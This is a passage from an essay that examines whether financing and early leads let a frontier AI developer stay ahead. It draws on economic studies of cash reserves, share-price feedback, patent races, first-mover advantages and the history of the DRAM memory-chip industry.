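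Cash matters as well as debt. *Financial Strength and Product Market Behavior* (Fresard, 2010) compared companies' cash reserves with those of their rivals in 105 product markets. Successful companies build up cash, so a simple comparison might only show that they stay successful. Fresard addressed this with two tests. The first used only the part of a company's cash that he could predict from how tangible its assets were, since tangible assets affect how easily a company can raise money but have little direct effect on its sales. The second covered industries where import tariffs suddenly fell. Companies then had to face new foreign competitors with the cash they already had, and those with more of it did better.

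Fresard found that a company with one standard deviation more cash than its rivals, a fairly ordinary advantage, increased its market share by 2.9 percent over the next two years. The effect was stronger when the rivals were financially weak, but it is modest. A company with 20 percent of its market would move to about 20.6 percent, and if it kept the same cash advantage for ten years it would reach about 23 percent. Fresard also found that the effect was twice as large in competitive markets as in concentrated ones, but an earlier version of the study reported the opposite, so this finding is not very reliable.

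The earlier version, in Fresard's 2009 thesis, *Three Essays on Corporate Cash Holdings*, found that companies gained market share when they spent their reserves on equipment, research and staff, but not when they spent them on advertising or acquisitions. Unspent cash also deterred competitors. When the companies already in a market held one standard deviation more cash, about 5 percent fewer newcomers entered. The thesis also cites a study of American drug companies by Schroth and Szalay, who found that large cash balances made a company more likely to win a patent race. Patent races resemble AI development more than supermarket competition does, because the companies are competing to discover something first.

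In another chapter of the thesis, Fresard found that companies added more to their cash reserves when their share price was high. A high price may therefore lead to more cash, and more cash to a larger share of the market. However, none of these studies measured the whole chain in the same companies, and the typical company in them was financing an established business. A frontier developer may need to raise several times its annual revenue, and a result about ordinary cash reserves may not hold at that scale. Haushalter, Klasa and Maxwell (2005), in *The Influence of Product Market Dynamics on the Firm's Cash Holdings*, also found that companies keep more cash when they face a greater risk that rivals will prey on them, which is a reason to expect some resistance from followers.

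### Share prices that change the business

Swings in a company's share price, like those on Anthropic's first day of trading, bring it no cash. But Bond and colleagues argue that share prices can still affect the company. Managers may learn from the market's view of their plans, or care about the share price because their pay depends on it. Credit-rating agencies also take the share price into account, and their ratings affect the company's borrowing costs. The investor George Soros calls this "reflexivity", meaning that prices can alter the profits they are supposed to reflect.

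Economists disagree about how much the stock market affects companies' investment. Morck, Shleifer and Vishny concluded in 1990 that the market was close to a sideshow, because share returns added little to a forecast of a company's investment once they knew its sales and cash flow. Bond and colleagues point out that, in the same study, a one-standard-deviation rise in a company's three-year return, after adjusting for the market, was associated with 31 percent higher growth in investment. VoxChina's *The Real Effects of the Chinese Stock Market* describes a 2019 survey in which more than 90 percent of Chinese listed companies said they followed the stock market closely, both to guide their investment and to get access to finance.

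A price can have this effect even if the people who set it are wrong. *Feedback and the Success of Irrational Investors* (Hirshleifer, Subrahmanyam and Titman, 2002) describes two companies with complementary products, such as computers and software. Some traders buy shares in the first company because of a theory unrelated to its business. The second company sees the price rise and can't tell whether the buyers know something, so it raises its estimate of future demand and invests more. That investment makes the first company's product more valuable and increases its earnings, which partly justifies the higher share price.

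In this model, traders who adopt the mistaken theory early can even earn more than traders with real information, because later believers push up both the price and the earnings. But the economy loses because the second company is investing based on a false signal. Baseless pessimism can likewise damage a sound company.

A data centre builder might respond to a sharp rise in an AI developer's valuation as the second company does, by investing more. In the model, that extra investment benefits the company whose shares went up. But data centres, most chips and many software tools can serve any developer. Enthusiasm about the leader could therefore lower costs for the whole industry and leave the gap between the leader and its rivals unchanged, unless the leader had reserved the new capacity for itself.

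Edmans, Goldstein and Jiang, in *Feedback Effects, Asymmetric Trading, and the Limits to Arbitrage*, give another reason why a former leader might keep its high valuation for a while. Managers who see their share price fall may correct the mistake behind the fall, which pushes the price back up. Selling on bad news is therefore less profitable, so fewer traders do it, and bad news enters prices more slowly than good news. A developer whose models had fallen behind could keep raising money cheaply during the delay.

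Staff, suppliers and customers can also reinforce a lead. In an earlier model by Subrahmanyam and Titman, as Hirshleifer and colleagues describe it, all three groups prefer to deal with a company whose share price is rising because they see it as a winner. An engineer who spends years learning a company's internal tools loses much of that investment if the company closes, and a cloud provider that builds a data centre for one developer needs that developer to survive to pay for it. These worries reinforce each other, because lenders have good reason to be nervous about a company that can't hire, as do recruits about one that can't borrow. A narrow lead might affect these groups' decisions more than it affects the product itself, if it is enough to convince everyone which company will win.

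### Money for the companies behind

Investors can have good reason to fund a follower even if they expect it to lose. Suppose the winner of a market will be worth $1 trillion and the loser nothing, and the follower has a 15 percent chance of winning. The follower is then worth $150 billion, so buying its shares at a valuation of $100 billion is a good investment, even though the company will probably fail. Investors who funded OpenAI while it trailed Anthropic may have been making this kind of bet. Investors can also own shares in both companies, which protects them if the leader changes and gives them little reason to pay for a price war.

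A chipmaker that sold to only one large developer would have to accept whatever price that developer offered, so it gains from keeping several customers in business. A supplier may therefore want to prevent any developer from winning outright, even though it prefers a likely winner when it signs a single contract.

Some followers don't need outside investors. Alphabet can pay for Google DeepMind's research out of its profits from search advertising, and Samsung's other businesses helped cover the early losses of its memory chip business. In such cases the follower may have more money than the leader, and the advantage described by the theory of predation would then belong to the follower. A parent company has limited patience, but it can see more of what its managers are doing than outside investors can, so it has less need to cut off funding after one bad year.

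Governments may support a follower for reasons other than profit. When European governments set up Airbus in 1970, American companies dominated the market for large airliners. The governments lent Airbus money to develop new aircraft and let it repay the loans out of later sales. Airbus did not deliver more airliners than Boeing until 2003, and a commercial lender would probably not have waited three decades for that. The World Trade Organization later ruled that some of the European support, and some American aid to Boeing, broke its rules.

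The general mood of investors also affects how easily companies raise money. In *Investment Cycles and Startup Innovation* (2013), Ramana Nanda and Matthew Rhodes-Kropf compared start-ups that first received venture capital in busy periods with those that first received it in quiet ones. Start-ups from the busy periods were more likely to go bankrupt, but those that went public had higher valuations and more patents than similar companies from quiet periods. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf think that investors take bigger risks on unproven ideas when they expect others to fund the next round. Plentiful capital can therefore help a leader's future challengers more than the leader, which could have raised funds anyway.

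### The telecom boom

The American telecommunications boom of the late 1990s is an extreme example of this. A 1996 law opened local telephone markets to competition, and internet traffic was growing quickly. Many people in the industry believed that traffic was doubling every hundred days, when it was actually doubling about once a year. Investors bought shares and bonds in dozens of companies that were laying fibre-optic cable, often along the same routes. Meanwhile, better equipment greatly increased how much data each fibre could carry.

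For a few years, high share prices helped telecom companies. WorldCom used mostly its own shares to buy MCI in 1998, although MCI had more than twice its revenue. Global Crossing, founded in 1997, was worth over $40 billion at its peak. But the same investors were funding these companies' competitors. By the early 2000s there was far more cable than anyone needed, and the price of carrying data collapsed. Global Crossing went bankrupt in January 2002. WorldCom, which had been hiding its troubles with false accounts, followed in July, in what was then the largest bankruptcy in American history.

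AI developers could fare better than these companies because AI models still differ in what they can do, whereas one company's cable carried data much like another's, so customers chose by price. But a developer that bought too many chips could fare worse. Unused fibre stays useful for decades, and later internet companies could use it cheaply, while AI chips become outdated within years, so the developer would have much less of value to sell.

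Access to money may matter most after a boom ends, when rivals no longer have the same access. Level 3, another builder of fibre networks, was also deep in debt in 2002, and its shares had lost most of their value. That July, the month WorldCom failed, it raised $500 million from a small group of investors including Warren Buffett's Berkshire Hathaway. Level 3 survived, and in 2011 it bought Global Crossing.

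## Whether leaders pull away or followers catch up

A developer that can raise unlimited money still has to decide whether a better model is worth the cost. *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter* (Gilbert 2006) defines a company's incentive to innovate as the profit it would earn if it invested minus the profit it would earn if it didn't. A leader usually earns more than a follower in both cases, so it isn't obvious which has more to gain. That depends largely on how much the leader would still earn if it didn't invest.

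### Pre-emption and the replacement effect

Suppose a leader earns $10 billion a year from the best model on the market, and a follower earns nothing. A better model is within reach, and only one company can have it, as with a patent. Yearly profits then depend on who gets it:

| Who gets the new model | Leader earns | Follower earns |
|---|---|---|
| The leader | $12 billion | $0 |
| The follower | $3 billion | $5 billion |
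| Nobody | $10 billion | $0 |

In *Preemptive Patenting and the Persistence of Monopoly* (1982), Richard Gilbert and David Newbery studied a race that works like an auction, where the company that spends the most is certain to win. Two competitors normally earn less between them than a monopolist would, so the leader has more to lose from competition than the follower has to gain. Counting only one year's profits, the follower would spend up to $5 billion. The leader would spend up to $9 billion, the difference between the $12 billion it earns as a monopolist and the $3 billion it would earn if it had to compete, so it wins and keeps its monopoly.

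Kenneth Arrow had reached the opposite conclusion in 1962 for a monopolist that faces no potential challenger. Such a company would gain only $2 billion from the new model, because most of the model's profit would replace profit the company already had. Economists call this the replacement effect.

Both arguments fit the example if *q* is the chance that the follower will get the new model if the leader doesn't. In Arrow's argument *q* is 0, and in Gilbert and Newbery's it is 1. Without the new model, the leader earns an average of $(10 − 7*q*) billion, so the model is worth $(2 + 7*q*) billion to it. The follower gains $5 billion whatever *q* is. The leader therefore has the stronger reason to invest only if *q* is above 3/7, or about 43 percent. At 20 percent, the leader gains $3.4 billion, so the follower should try harder.

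Pre-emption therefore depends on the leader being fairly sure that someone else will succeed if it doesn't. Jennifer Reinganum's *Uncertain Innovation and the Persistence of Monopoly* (1983) drops this assumption. In that model, nobody knows when a discovery will come, and the leader is in less of a hurry because it keeps earning its old profits while it waits. The result is clearest for a "drastic" innovation, which makes the old product worthless. In the example, the follower would then earn $12 billion by winning, and the leader would earn nothing by losing. The new model would be worth 2 + 10*q* billion dollars to the leader, which is less than $12 billion unless the follower is certain to succeed. A later paper by Reinganum models a series of innovations, in which each winner has a temporary monopoly until a more inventive challenger replaces it.

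In frontier AI, *q* is probably high, since several companies keep releasing better models. A leader that stood still would soon lose customers, which weakens the replacement effect. But if *q* is 95 percent and the innovation is drastic, the new model is worth $11.5 billion to the leader and $12 billion to the follower, so neither has much more reason to invest than the other. The example also exaggerates how much the leader gains by innovating first. A patent would keep rivals out, but in AI they can usually build a similar model a few months later.

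A leader may not develop the new model itself, even if it values the model most. Salant (1982), in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"*, points out that their result assumes companies can't sell patents. If they can, the company that is better at research always wins the race. A follower that could build the new model more cheaply would build it and sell it to the leader for between $5 billion and $9 billion. The leader would keep its market but give the follower part of the profit.

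### Why a rival might give up

A small lead can also discourage the follower from competing at all. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) models two equally capable companies, one of which starts slightly earlier. Research loses money at first, but a company's chance of a discovery rises with experience. The patent would be worth pursuing for one company alone, but if both stayed in the race until the end, both would lose money on average.

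The company that started first will be the first to reach the point where continuing is profitable whatever its rival does. From then on it will never quit, so the follower would have to quit instead. The follower foresees this and drops out at the beginning, even if its chance of making the discovery is almost as good as the leader's. Fudenberg and his co-authors call this "ε-preemption", after the Greek letter mathematicians use for an arbitrarily small quantity.

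The result holds only if the follower can't leapfrog the leader. If the research has two stages, a lucky breakthrough in the first can put the follower ahead, so the follower may have reason to stay in the race. The follower can also leapfrog the leader if companies learn of each other's progress only after a delay.

Suppose the prize is $20 billion and, in each period, a company can advance one step for $1 billion or sprint two steps for $3 billion. A follower two or more steps behind gives up. If the leader has one step left and the follower has two, both must keep their moves unpredictable. The follower sprints 20 percent of the time and otherwise gives up, while the leader sprints 70 percent of the time in case the follower does too. The follower draws level only if it sprints and the leader doesn't, which happens 6 percent of the time. The shorter the delay, the closer a follower has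 to be to stay in the race.

AI developers keep much of their research secret, which in this model gives followers a reason to continue. A more important difference is that the AI market has supported more than one company. A developer with the second-best model can still sell it, and no final patent ends the race. A rival is unlikely to quit over a small lead while it can fund its research from sales or investors.

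Cabral and Riordan (1994), in *The Learning Curve, Market Dominance, and Predatory Pricing*, study a race for customers instead. Two companies set prices for one buyer after another, and each sale lowers the seller's future costs. A longer lead can make a company more likely to win the next sale, for example if both companies care very little about future profits or care about them almost as much as present ones. But Cabral and Riordan also construct cases in which it doesn't. Where a longer lead does have this effect, learning leaves the companies worse off, because they give away its benefits to win early customers. A leader's growing market share may therefore bring it less money for research than one would expect from its sales.

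### Whether the gap grows

*A Model of the Evolution of Duopoly* (Budd, Harris and Vickers, 1993) examines whether the gap between two companies tends to grow or shrink. In the model, both companies continually choose how hard to work, and luck also affects their progress. The contest tends to move towards whichever position gives the two companies the larger combined payoff (profits minus the cost of their efforts).

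Suppose two companies would earn $4 billion each if they were level, but a clear leader would earn $11 billion and its follower nothing. Staying ahead is worth $7 billion to the leader, while catching up is worth only $4 billion to the follower, so the leader tries harder. Now suppose they would earn $6 billion each if they were level, but a leader would earn $9 billion and its follower $1 billion. Catching up is then worth $5 billion to the follower, while staying ahead is worth only $3 billion to the leader, so the follower tries harder and the gap tends to close.

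Companies with nearly identical products are closer to the first case, because a price war destroys their profits when neither is ahead. If one AI developer's models were better at programming and another's at conversation, both developers could do well, as in the second case. But expectations about effort can also reinforce themselves. In some of Budd and colleagues' simulations, the follower worked harder even though every other effect favoured the leader.

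Athey and Schmutzler (2001), in *Investment and market dominance*, allow for more than two companies. They distinguish weak increasing dominance, in which leaders invest more than followers, from strong increasing dominance, in which leaders' market shares also grow. If companies don't look far ahead, or if they fix their investment plans in advance, leaders tend to invest more under four conditions:

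- One company's investment makes further investment less worthwhile for its rivals.
- A company gains more from investing when it is already strong.
- It gains less when its rivals are strong.
- Improvement doesn't cost the leader much more than it costs the others.

Many standard models of competition meet the first three conditions, mainly because of scale. If a company handles a billion requests a day, saving a tenth of a cent on each is worth $1 million a day. The same saving is worth $100,000 a day to a company with a tenth of the traffic, so the larger company can justify spending ten times as much to achieve it.

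Investing more doesn't guarantee a larger share, though. Suppose a leader has sales of 60 and its follower has 40. If the leader's greater investment adds 12 and the follower's adds 10, the leader's share falls from 60 percent to 59 percent. Weak dominance is more likely to become strong when investment takes customers from rivals than when it brings new customers into the market. Frontier AI has been growing quickly, so a leader could outspend every rival and still lose share. Athey and Schmutzler also warn that if old advantages fade fast enough, market shares may become equal even while the leader keeps investing more, which is a serious concern for companies whose models soon become outdated.

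Other forces help the follower more directly. A leader may run out of easy improvements. When a radical innovation takes every company to the same new level, the follower makes a bigger jump for the same money. Customers who find it hard to switch can make a leader compete less aggressively, since any discount it offered to new customers would have to go to all its loyal ones too. And when more than two patient companies compete, each may invest partly to influence what the others do next, which can overturn the leader's advantage.

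The choice of research projects also affects whether the leader stays ahead. In a theory by Cabral that Athey and Schmutzler describe, the leader prefers projects that will succeed or fail along with the follower's, because its lead then survives either way. To get ahead, the follower needs a project that can succeed when the leader's fails.

Some evidence suggests that followers try harder. *Competition Innovation and the Effect of Knowledge Accumulation* (2023) cites studies by Khanna, by Lerner, and by Czarnitzki and Kraft in which companies that were behind invested to catch up. But among makers of the machines that print chips, established companies spent more than newcomers on small improvements, while their research into radically new designs was less productive than the newcomers'. A leader's extra money may therefore help most while the industry keeps improving the same technology.

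### Close races and one-sided ones

*Competition and Innovation: An Inverted-U Relationship* (Philippe Aghion and colleagues, 2005) distinguishes industries where two companies are level from those where one leads. Suppose a leader earns $10 billion, a follower earns nothing, and level companies earn $4 billion each. If tougher competition cuts that $4 billion to $1 billion, a level company gains $9 billion by moving ahead, up from $6 billion, but a follower gains only $1 billion by catching up, down from $4 billion. Tougher competition therefore encourages level companies to innovate but discourages followers.

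Aghion and colleagues compared the patents of British listed companies in 17 industries between 1973 and 1994. Innovation rose with competition up to a point, then fell as competition increased further, and this pattern was stronger in industries where companies had similar technology. Aamir Rafique Hashmi later found a mildly negative relationship in American data, so the pattern may not hold everywhere.

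The model is also a poor test of whether a lead can keep growing, because it limits the gap to one step. When a leader innovates, the follower automatically copies the leader's previous technology, so the leader gains nothing by innovating again and stops investing. An AI leader that could keep its methods secret would have more reason to keep investing. The theory's account of followers applies better to AI, since steep price cuts lower the reward for building an AI model that only matches the best one.

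### How often pioneers stayed in front

Historical studies avoid some of these assumptions by looking at what happened to early entrants. Marvin Lieberman and David Montgomery's *First-Mover Advantages* (1988) identifies three ways a pioneer can benefit: staying ahead in technology, taking scarce resources before others do, or winning customers who then find it hard to switch. Reserving chips years in advance is an example of the second. But fast followers avoid much of the pioneer's expense, and they may respond better when technology or customers' needs change.

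Until the early 1990s, most studies found that pioneers did well, holding about 30 percent of their markets on average. Golder and Tellis (1993), in *Pioneer Advantage*, suspected that the data were misleading. The main databases left out companies that had failed, and companies classified themselves. In one database, 52 percent claimed to be pioneers. Golder and Tellis instead used articles and books, many written when the markets were new, to find the first company to sell each product.

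They also identified each market's "early leader", the company with the largest share when sales began to grow quickly. In the 36 product categories with enough information, the two groups had done very differently by about 1990:

| | Pioneers | Early leaders |
|---|---|---|
| Failed | 47% | 8% |
| Average market share, counting failures as zero | 10% | 28% |
| Still first in the market | 11% | 53% |

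On average, early leaders entered 13 years after the pioneers, or five years after in markets that began after the Second World War. In those newer markets, the typical pioneer led for only five years. Ampex sold the first video recorders and MITS sold the first personal computers, but neither led its market for long.

The choice of products doesn't seem to explain the result. Golder and Tellis began with 17 mostly recent consumer products and were surprised by how badly the pioneers had done. They then added 12 products from a list of brands that had led in 1923, most of which still led in 1983, and seven products with famous pioneers. Both additions should have favoured pioneers, yet the pioneers had failed in half of the 12 and in two of the seven.

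Critics object to how the study defines markets. It treats Xerox as a latecomer to copying machines because 3M began selling one nine years earlier. But Xerox's 1959 machine copied onto ordinary paper, so Xerox pioneered the narrower market for plain-paper copiers. Golder and Tellis reply that every leader would count as a pioneer if markets were defined narrowly enough. Their study also measures market share, not profit, so a pioneer that failed may still have earned a good return.

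The study attributes the early leaders' success to their willingness to commit large resources to building the market. This supports the idea that money can make an early lead last, although the study didn't measure how much companies spent or how well they were managed. Companies had also already beaten their first competitors by the time they counted as early leaders, so they were probably better companies to begin with.

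The two groups' results make it hard to give OpenAI a single base rate. If ChatGPT's release in November 2022 created a new market, OpenAI was the pioneer, and the comparable figure is 11 percent. If OpenAI counts as the company that led when the market began to grow quickly, the figure is 53 percent. Both figures mostly describe household products over several decades. The typical post-war pioneer led for only five years, but that is still longer than ChatGPT had existed by December 2026. A lead of only a few years would be a poor basis for lasting market dominance, but it might still matter a great deal if a company could use it to do something irreversible.

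### Windows for latecomers

*Catch-up Cycles and Changes in Industrial Leadership* (Keun Lee and Franco Malerba, 2017) describes three kinds of "window" that can help latecomers take industrial leadership from another country's companies. A new technology may make the leader's experience less valuable, a change in demand may create customers whom the leader serves badly, or a government may change the rules or support its own companies. For leadership to change, the latecomer also needs the skills to use the window, and the leader has to respond poorly.

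Mobile phones went through two such cycles. Motorola led in analogue phones. Nokia overtook it in 1998, after digital networks spread, and then lost its lead when Apple and Samsung did better with smartphones. Lee and Malerba call the leader's difficulty the "incumbent trap". The old technology is still profitable when the new one appears, so keeping it can look sensible, much as in Arrow's replacement effect.

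These cases can't show how often latecomers succeed, because Lee and Malerba chose industries in which leadership had changed. They are more useful for seeing where a challenge might come from. In AI, a new training method could open a technological window, and business customers who care more about programming than conversation could open a demand window. Export controls, a change in the rules, hold back Chinese developers but also give their government a reason to support them.

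AI may offer latecomers more chances than the phone industry did, because new models appear every few months. But most new models build on earlier ones, so a new generation doesn't necessarily make the leader's experience obsolete. Better AI models also speed up AI research, a feedback loop the phone industry didn't have. If that loop becomes strong, a leader that keeps its best model to itself could stay ahead longer than the record of earlier industries suggests.

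## Memory chips: how DRAM went from many makers to three

Dynamic random access memory (DRAM) chips hold the data a computer is working on, and phones, laptops and AI data centres all need them. Chips that meet the same industry standard are interchangeable, so buyers choose mostly by price and makers compete mostly on cost. These conditions should suit a capital feedback loop, in which a company that gets ahead sells more chips, lowers its costs through practice and can spend its profits on the next factory. The industry dates from 1970, so there is half a century of evidence on whether its early leaders stayed ahead.

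As much as 90 percent of a new chip's early output can be defective, and experience can bring that below 10 percent, according to Irwin and Klenow (1994) in *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry*. Lee (2015), in *The Chicken Game and the Amplified Semiconductor Cycle*, puts the cost of the smallest efficient chip factory at $4 million in 1971 and $3 billion in 2004. Companies can't recover most of that cost, so they tend to keep producing even when prices are very low. Prices also fall quickly over a chip's life. A 4-megabit chip cost about $40 when large-scale production began and about $2 four years later. When chips run short, many companies build factories at once, and by the time these open there may be far too many chips.

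### Who led, and for how long

Intel sold the first successful DRAM chip in 1970. Rumelt writes in *Intel's Fall From Grace* that its market share fell from more than 80 percent in the 1970s to 2 or 3 percent by 1984. The first companies to catch up were also American. In a passage quoted by Commoncog, Andy Grove, who later ran Intel, describes an analyst who scored each generation of chips like a round of boxing, giving one to Intel, the next to Mostek and the next to Texas Instruments.

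Japanese companies overtook the Americans in the early 1980s, and the leading company kept changing. A former head of Samsung's memory business, whom Lee quotes, recalled that NEC led in 256-kilobit chips, Toshiba in 1-megabit chips and Hitachi in 4-megabit chips. *Dynamic Catch-Up Strategy, Capability Expansion and Changing Windows of Opportunity* (Shin, 2015) dates Samsung's lead in DRAM to 1992. Samsung then stayed in front for more than 30 years.

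In the third quarter of 2021, Samsung had 44 percent of DRAM revenue and its Korean rival SK Hynix had 27.2 percent, according to Asia Business Daily's *Samsung Electronics Increases DRAM Market Share to 44% in Q3*. SK Hynix overtook it in early 2025 with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a stack of DRAM chips that sits beside an AI processor and feeds it data very quickly. It held first place for three quarters, as Asia Business Daily's *SK Hynix Maintains Top DRAM Market Share for Third Consecutive Quarter* reports, and then lost it again:

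| Share of DRAM revenue | Samsung | SK Hynix |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2025 | 32.6% | 33.2% |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 36.0% | 32.1% |
| First quarter of 2026 | 38.5% | 28.8% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 39.4% | 24.9% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 37.8% | 28.7% |

These estimates are from the market research firm TrendForce. The 2025 figures come from TrendForce (2025) and a later TrendForce release, and the 2026 figures come from Evertiq's *DRAM industry revenue surges 59.5% in Q2 as supply lags demand* (2026) and *DRAM revenue jumps 24.5% as cloud giants keep ordering* (2026). Another firm, China Flash Market, estimated that Samsung was already narrowly ahead in the third quarter of 2025, according to Asia Business Daily's *Samsung Electronics Reclaims Top Spot in Global DRAM Market*.

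Samsung's return owed a lot to higher prices for ordinary memory. DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 369 percent higher than a year earlier, although the amount of memory shipped grew by only about 4 percent. HBM revenue nearly doubled, but revenue from ordinary DRAM grew faster, so HBM's share fell, according to estimates by the research firm Counterpoint in 凤凰网's *全球DRAM营收同比暴增369%* (2026). SK Hynix had also sold more of its output on long-term contracts, which held back its prices in the first half of the year, according to TrendForce's *DRAM Industry Analysis-3Q26* (2026). A company can therefore lose first place by revenue without falling behind in technology.

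These positions are hard to forecast even a few months ahead. In the second quarter of 2026, Micron, the third-largest maker, was less than two percentage points behind SK Hynix. A Counterpoint analyst in ICTbusiness' *AI Demand Reshapes DRAM Rankings in 2Q26* (2026) thought Micron would probably take second place soon, but a quarter later it was eight points behind.

### What companies learned from making chips

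Irwin and Klenow studied how much of a DRAM maker's experience stays inside the company. They used quarterly prices and shipments from the consulting firm Dataquest for 1974 to 1992. The data covered 32 companies and seven generations of chips, from 4 kilobits to 16 megabits, but left out companies such as IBM that made DRAM only for their own use.

They had no figures for production costs, so they inferred them from market shares. Every maker received about the same price for a given chip, and a company with lower costs could profitably sell more of them. In the standard model of competition that they used, the cost of making one more chip is

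cost = price × (1 − market share / 1.8),

where 1.8 means that a price cut of 1 percent raises total sales by 1.8 percent. If a chip sells for $10, a company with 18 percent of the market must have a cost of $9, and one with 9 percent must have a cost of $9.50. Companies may sell early chips at a loss for the sake of practice, so this cost already subtracts what they expect the practice to save them later.

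On average, costs fell by about 20 percent each time a company's experience doubled. Companies also learned from each other. A chip made by another company added about 30 percent as much to a company's experience as one of its own. Companies learned as much from foreign companies as from domestic ones, and Japanese companies learned no faster than the rest.

This was enough to remove most of a leader's cost advantage. Suppose the industry has made a billion chips of one type, 200 million of them by the leader and 100 million by a follower. If companies learned only from their own chips, the leader would have twice the experience and 20 percent lower costs. But if each chip made by another company counts as 0.3 of a company's own, the leader has the experience of 440 million chips (200 + 0.3 × 800) and the follower that of 370 million (100 + 0.3 × 900). The leader's costs are then only about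 5 percent lower.

Even less experience carried over from one generation of chips to the next. Irwin and Klenow compared seven chips with their predecessors and found that experience with the older chip helped meaningfully in only two cases. For a company learning to produce 16-kilobit chips, making a 4-kilobit chip helped about 36 percent as much as making a 16-kilobit chip. For the step from 256 kilobits to 1 megabit, the figure was about 13 percent. Experience with the previous generation made practically no difference in the two newest generations.

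A leader therefore had to start near the top of a new learning curve every three to five years. A follower that couldn't match its costs on the current chip could skip that chip and try to be early with the next one. Seven companies entered the market and five left with the 64-kilobit generation, and four more entered and three left with the next. None of the three largest makers of 2026 had sold the 4-kilobit or 16-kilobit chips in the study. Fujitsu, Hitachi, NEC and Texas Instruments sold all seven generations but have since left the business.

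Some of the estimates are fragile. When Irwin and Klenow allowed for a steady change in costs over time, the learning rate for 1-megabit chips dropped from 18 percent to about 1 percent, although the average for all generations barely changed. The data end in the year Samsung took the lead, so they cover only the period when leaders changed often, and experience may have carried over better afterwards.

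Besides production experience, a leader can bring other advantages to the next generation of chips, above all money. *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing* (1998) finds that chipmakers learn through deliberate work on their production methods and learn little from production volume alone. They also lose some of what they learned when they move a process to a new factory. A company that can pay for more work on its production methods may therefore learn faster than its output would suggest.

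### Investing through the slumps

Most American DRAM makers sold little besides chips, so they cut investment when chips sold badly. Antitrust rules stopped AT&T and IBM, which had plenty of other income, from selling chips on the open market. Japanese DRAM makers belonged to large electronics groups that could move profits from other products into chips, and government policy kept bank loans cheap. From 1973 to 1978, which included the first oil crisis, American makers spent 12 percent of their sales on plant and equipment, while Japanese makers spent 17.8 percent.

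Shin attributes Japan's success to its strategy as well as its money. Japanese companies had repeatedly caught up with an American chip just as the Americans brought out its successor. In the late 1970s they began developing two generations of chips at once and concentrated on manufacturing them cheaply and well. When Hewlett-Packard tested 16-kilobit chips in 1980, those from the best American supplier had six times as many errors as those from the worst Japanese one.

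Samsung later used the same strategy with less help. A Korean government research institute argued in a confidential report that a chip industry needed a population of more than 100 million and a large home market, neither of which Korea had. Samsung went ahead with money from the other businesses in its group. In the 1980s, Korean memory makers invested an amount equal to more than half their sales. From 1988 to 1991, Samsung invested an average of $396 million a year in DRAM, 2.3 times as much as Toshiba, the biggest Japanese spender.

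Samsung also invested when others were reluctant, which economists call counter-cyclical investment. Chipmakers cut chips from round slices of silicon called wafers, and around 1990 they had to decide whether to move from 6-inch to 8-inch wafers. At normal prices, the equipment for 8-inch wafers cost 1.4 times as much per wafer and produced 1.8 times as much, which reduced the investment needed for a given output by 22 percent. Samsung bought during a recession, when suppliers offered heavy discounts, so it paid only 1.2 times as much and reduced that investment by a third.

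The Japanese leaders could have afforded to do the same. In 1987, Hitachi and Toshiba each had about the same sales as the entire Samsung group. But they expected thin profits from DRAM and were shifting investment to more specialised chips. Toshiba and NEC also made a technical mistake. As chips became more crowded, makers had to either dig trenches into the silicon or stack memory cells on top of it. The leading companies were evenly divided over which to do. Toshiba and NEC chose trenches, which they later had to abandon. Samsung chose stacking, but with worse luck it might have spent just as much and failed.

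A trade dispute helped Samsung too. In 1986, the United States and Japan agreed on measures that set a floor on DRAM prices, so newcomers could earn back some of their investment instead of facing a price war. Irwin and Klenow estimate that the agreement had about the same effect on 64-kilobit and 256-kilobit chips as a 25 percent rise in Japanese makers' costs.

After taking the lead, Samsung could pay for much more investment out of its sales. Before then, its chip division had spent 40 percent of its revenue on plant and equipment, about twice the industry average. From 1993 to 2003 it spent 26 percent, only slightly more than the industry's 23 percent. Yet its investment in DRAM grew to an average of $1.13 billion a year between 1993 and 2000, or 4.7 times the average of the four main Japanese makers. According to Lee, Samsung built up cash from its profits and spent it during downturns,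 while its rivals were cutting back.

This is the clearest case of the capital feedback loop in the history of DRAM, but revenue mainly drove it, and a high share price contributed little. The loop began only after Samsung had spent a decade as a follower dependent on its parent group.

### The race before the 2008 crash

Lenders and investors funded Samsung's challengers generously when business was good. During a DRAM shortage in 2006, every maker earned unusually high profits. At the end of that year, Powerchip of Taiwan had an operating margin of 43%, compared with Samsung's 31%. Taiwan's financial sector put about $25 billion into the island's DRAM makers. Elpida, which NEC and Hitachi had formed from their DRAM businesses, announced that it intended to overtake Samsung after 2010.

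Makers had expected Microsoft's new operating system, Windows Vista, to create far more demand for memory than it did. By the second quarter of 2007, most were losing money, but they kept expanding because each hoped larger and newer factories would lower its costs. In earlier slumps, Samsung had switched some production lines from DRAM to flash memory. This time it made 31 percent more DRAM than a year before. In 2008 the price of one common chip fell from $2.29 to $0.58, and some chips sold for less than their materials cost.

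Samsung's behaviour fits the "long purse" theory, in which a rich company outlasts poorer rivals in a price war. But Samsung was also defending its position against competitors that had started to expand first, and its new factories lowered its costs, so it would have had reason to build them even if it didn't expect any rival to go bankrupt.

The German maker Qimonda failed first. Its parent company, Infineon, had spun it off in 2006, so it entered the slump without a large corporate group committed to covering its losses. Qimonda also still used trench capacitors in its chips. Infineon and the state of Saxony tried to arrange a rescue, but Qimonda filed for insolvency in January 2009.

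Elpida lasted three years longer. In 2009 a Japanese state bank bought 30 billion yen of its shares, and the same bank and 14 private ones lent it another 110 billion yen. Elpida continued to invest heavily to keep up with Samsung and filed for bankruptcy in February 2012 with $5.6 billion of debt. By then demand was shifting from PCs to phones. Samsung had developed memory for phones and servers that sold at higher prices, and it stayed profitable between 2010 and 2012 while its rivals lost money.

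The crash removed two of Samsung's competitors but strengthened a third. Micron bought Elpida in 2013, and Micron's share of the memory market rose from 12.8 to 21.6 percent within a year. When a company fails, its factories and customers can go to another competitor instead of the market leader.

### Hynix and CXMT

Hynix, which eventually overtook Samsung, had itself nearly failed. It was formed in 1999 by merging Hyundai's and LG's chip businesses, and was deep in debt when DRAM prices collapsed in 2001. Its creditors, mostly Korean banks, postponed repayments, lent it more and exchanged much of its debt for shares, which made them its majority owners. In 2002 Hynix's board rejected a plan to sell its memory business to Micron. The following year, the United States and the European Union put extra duties on Hynix's chips because they considered part of the rescue a government subsidy.

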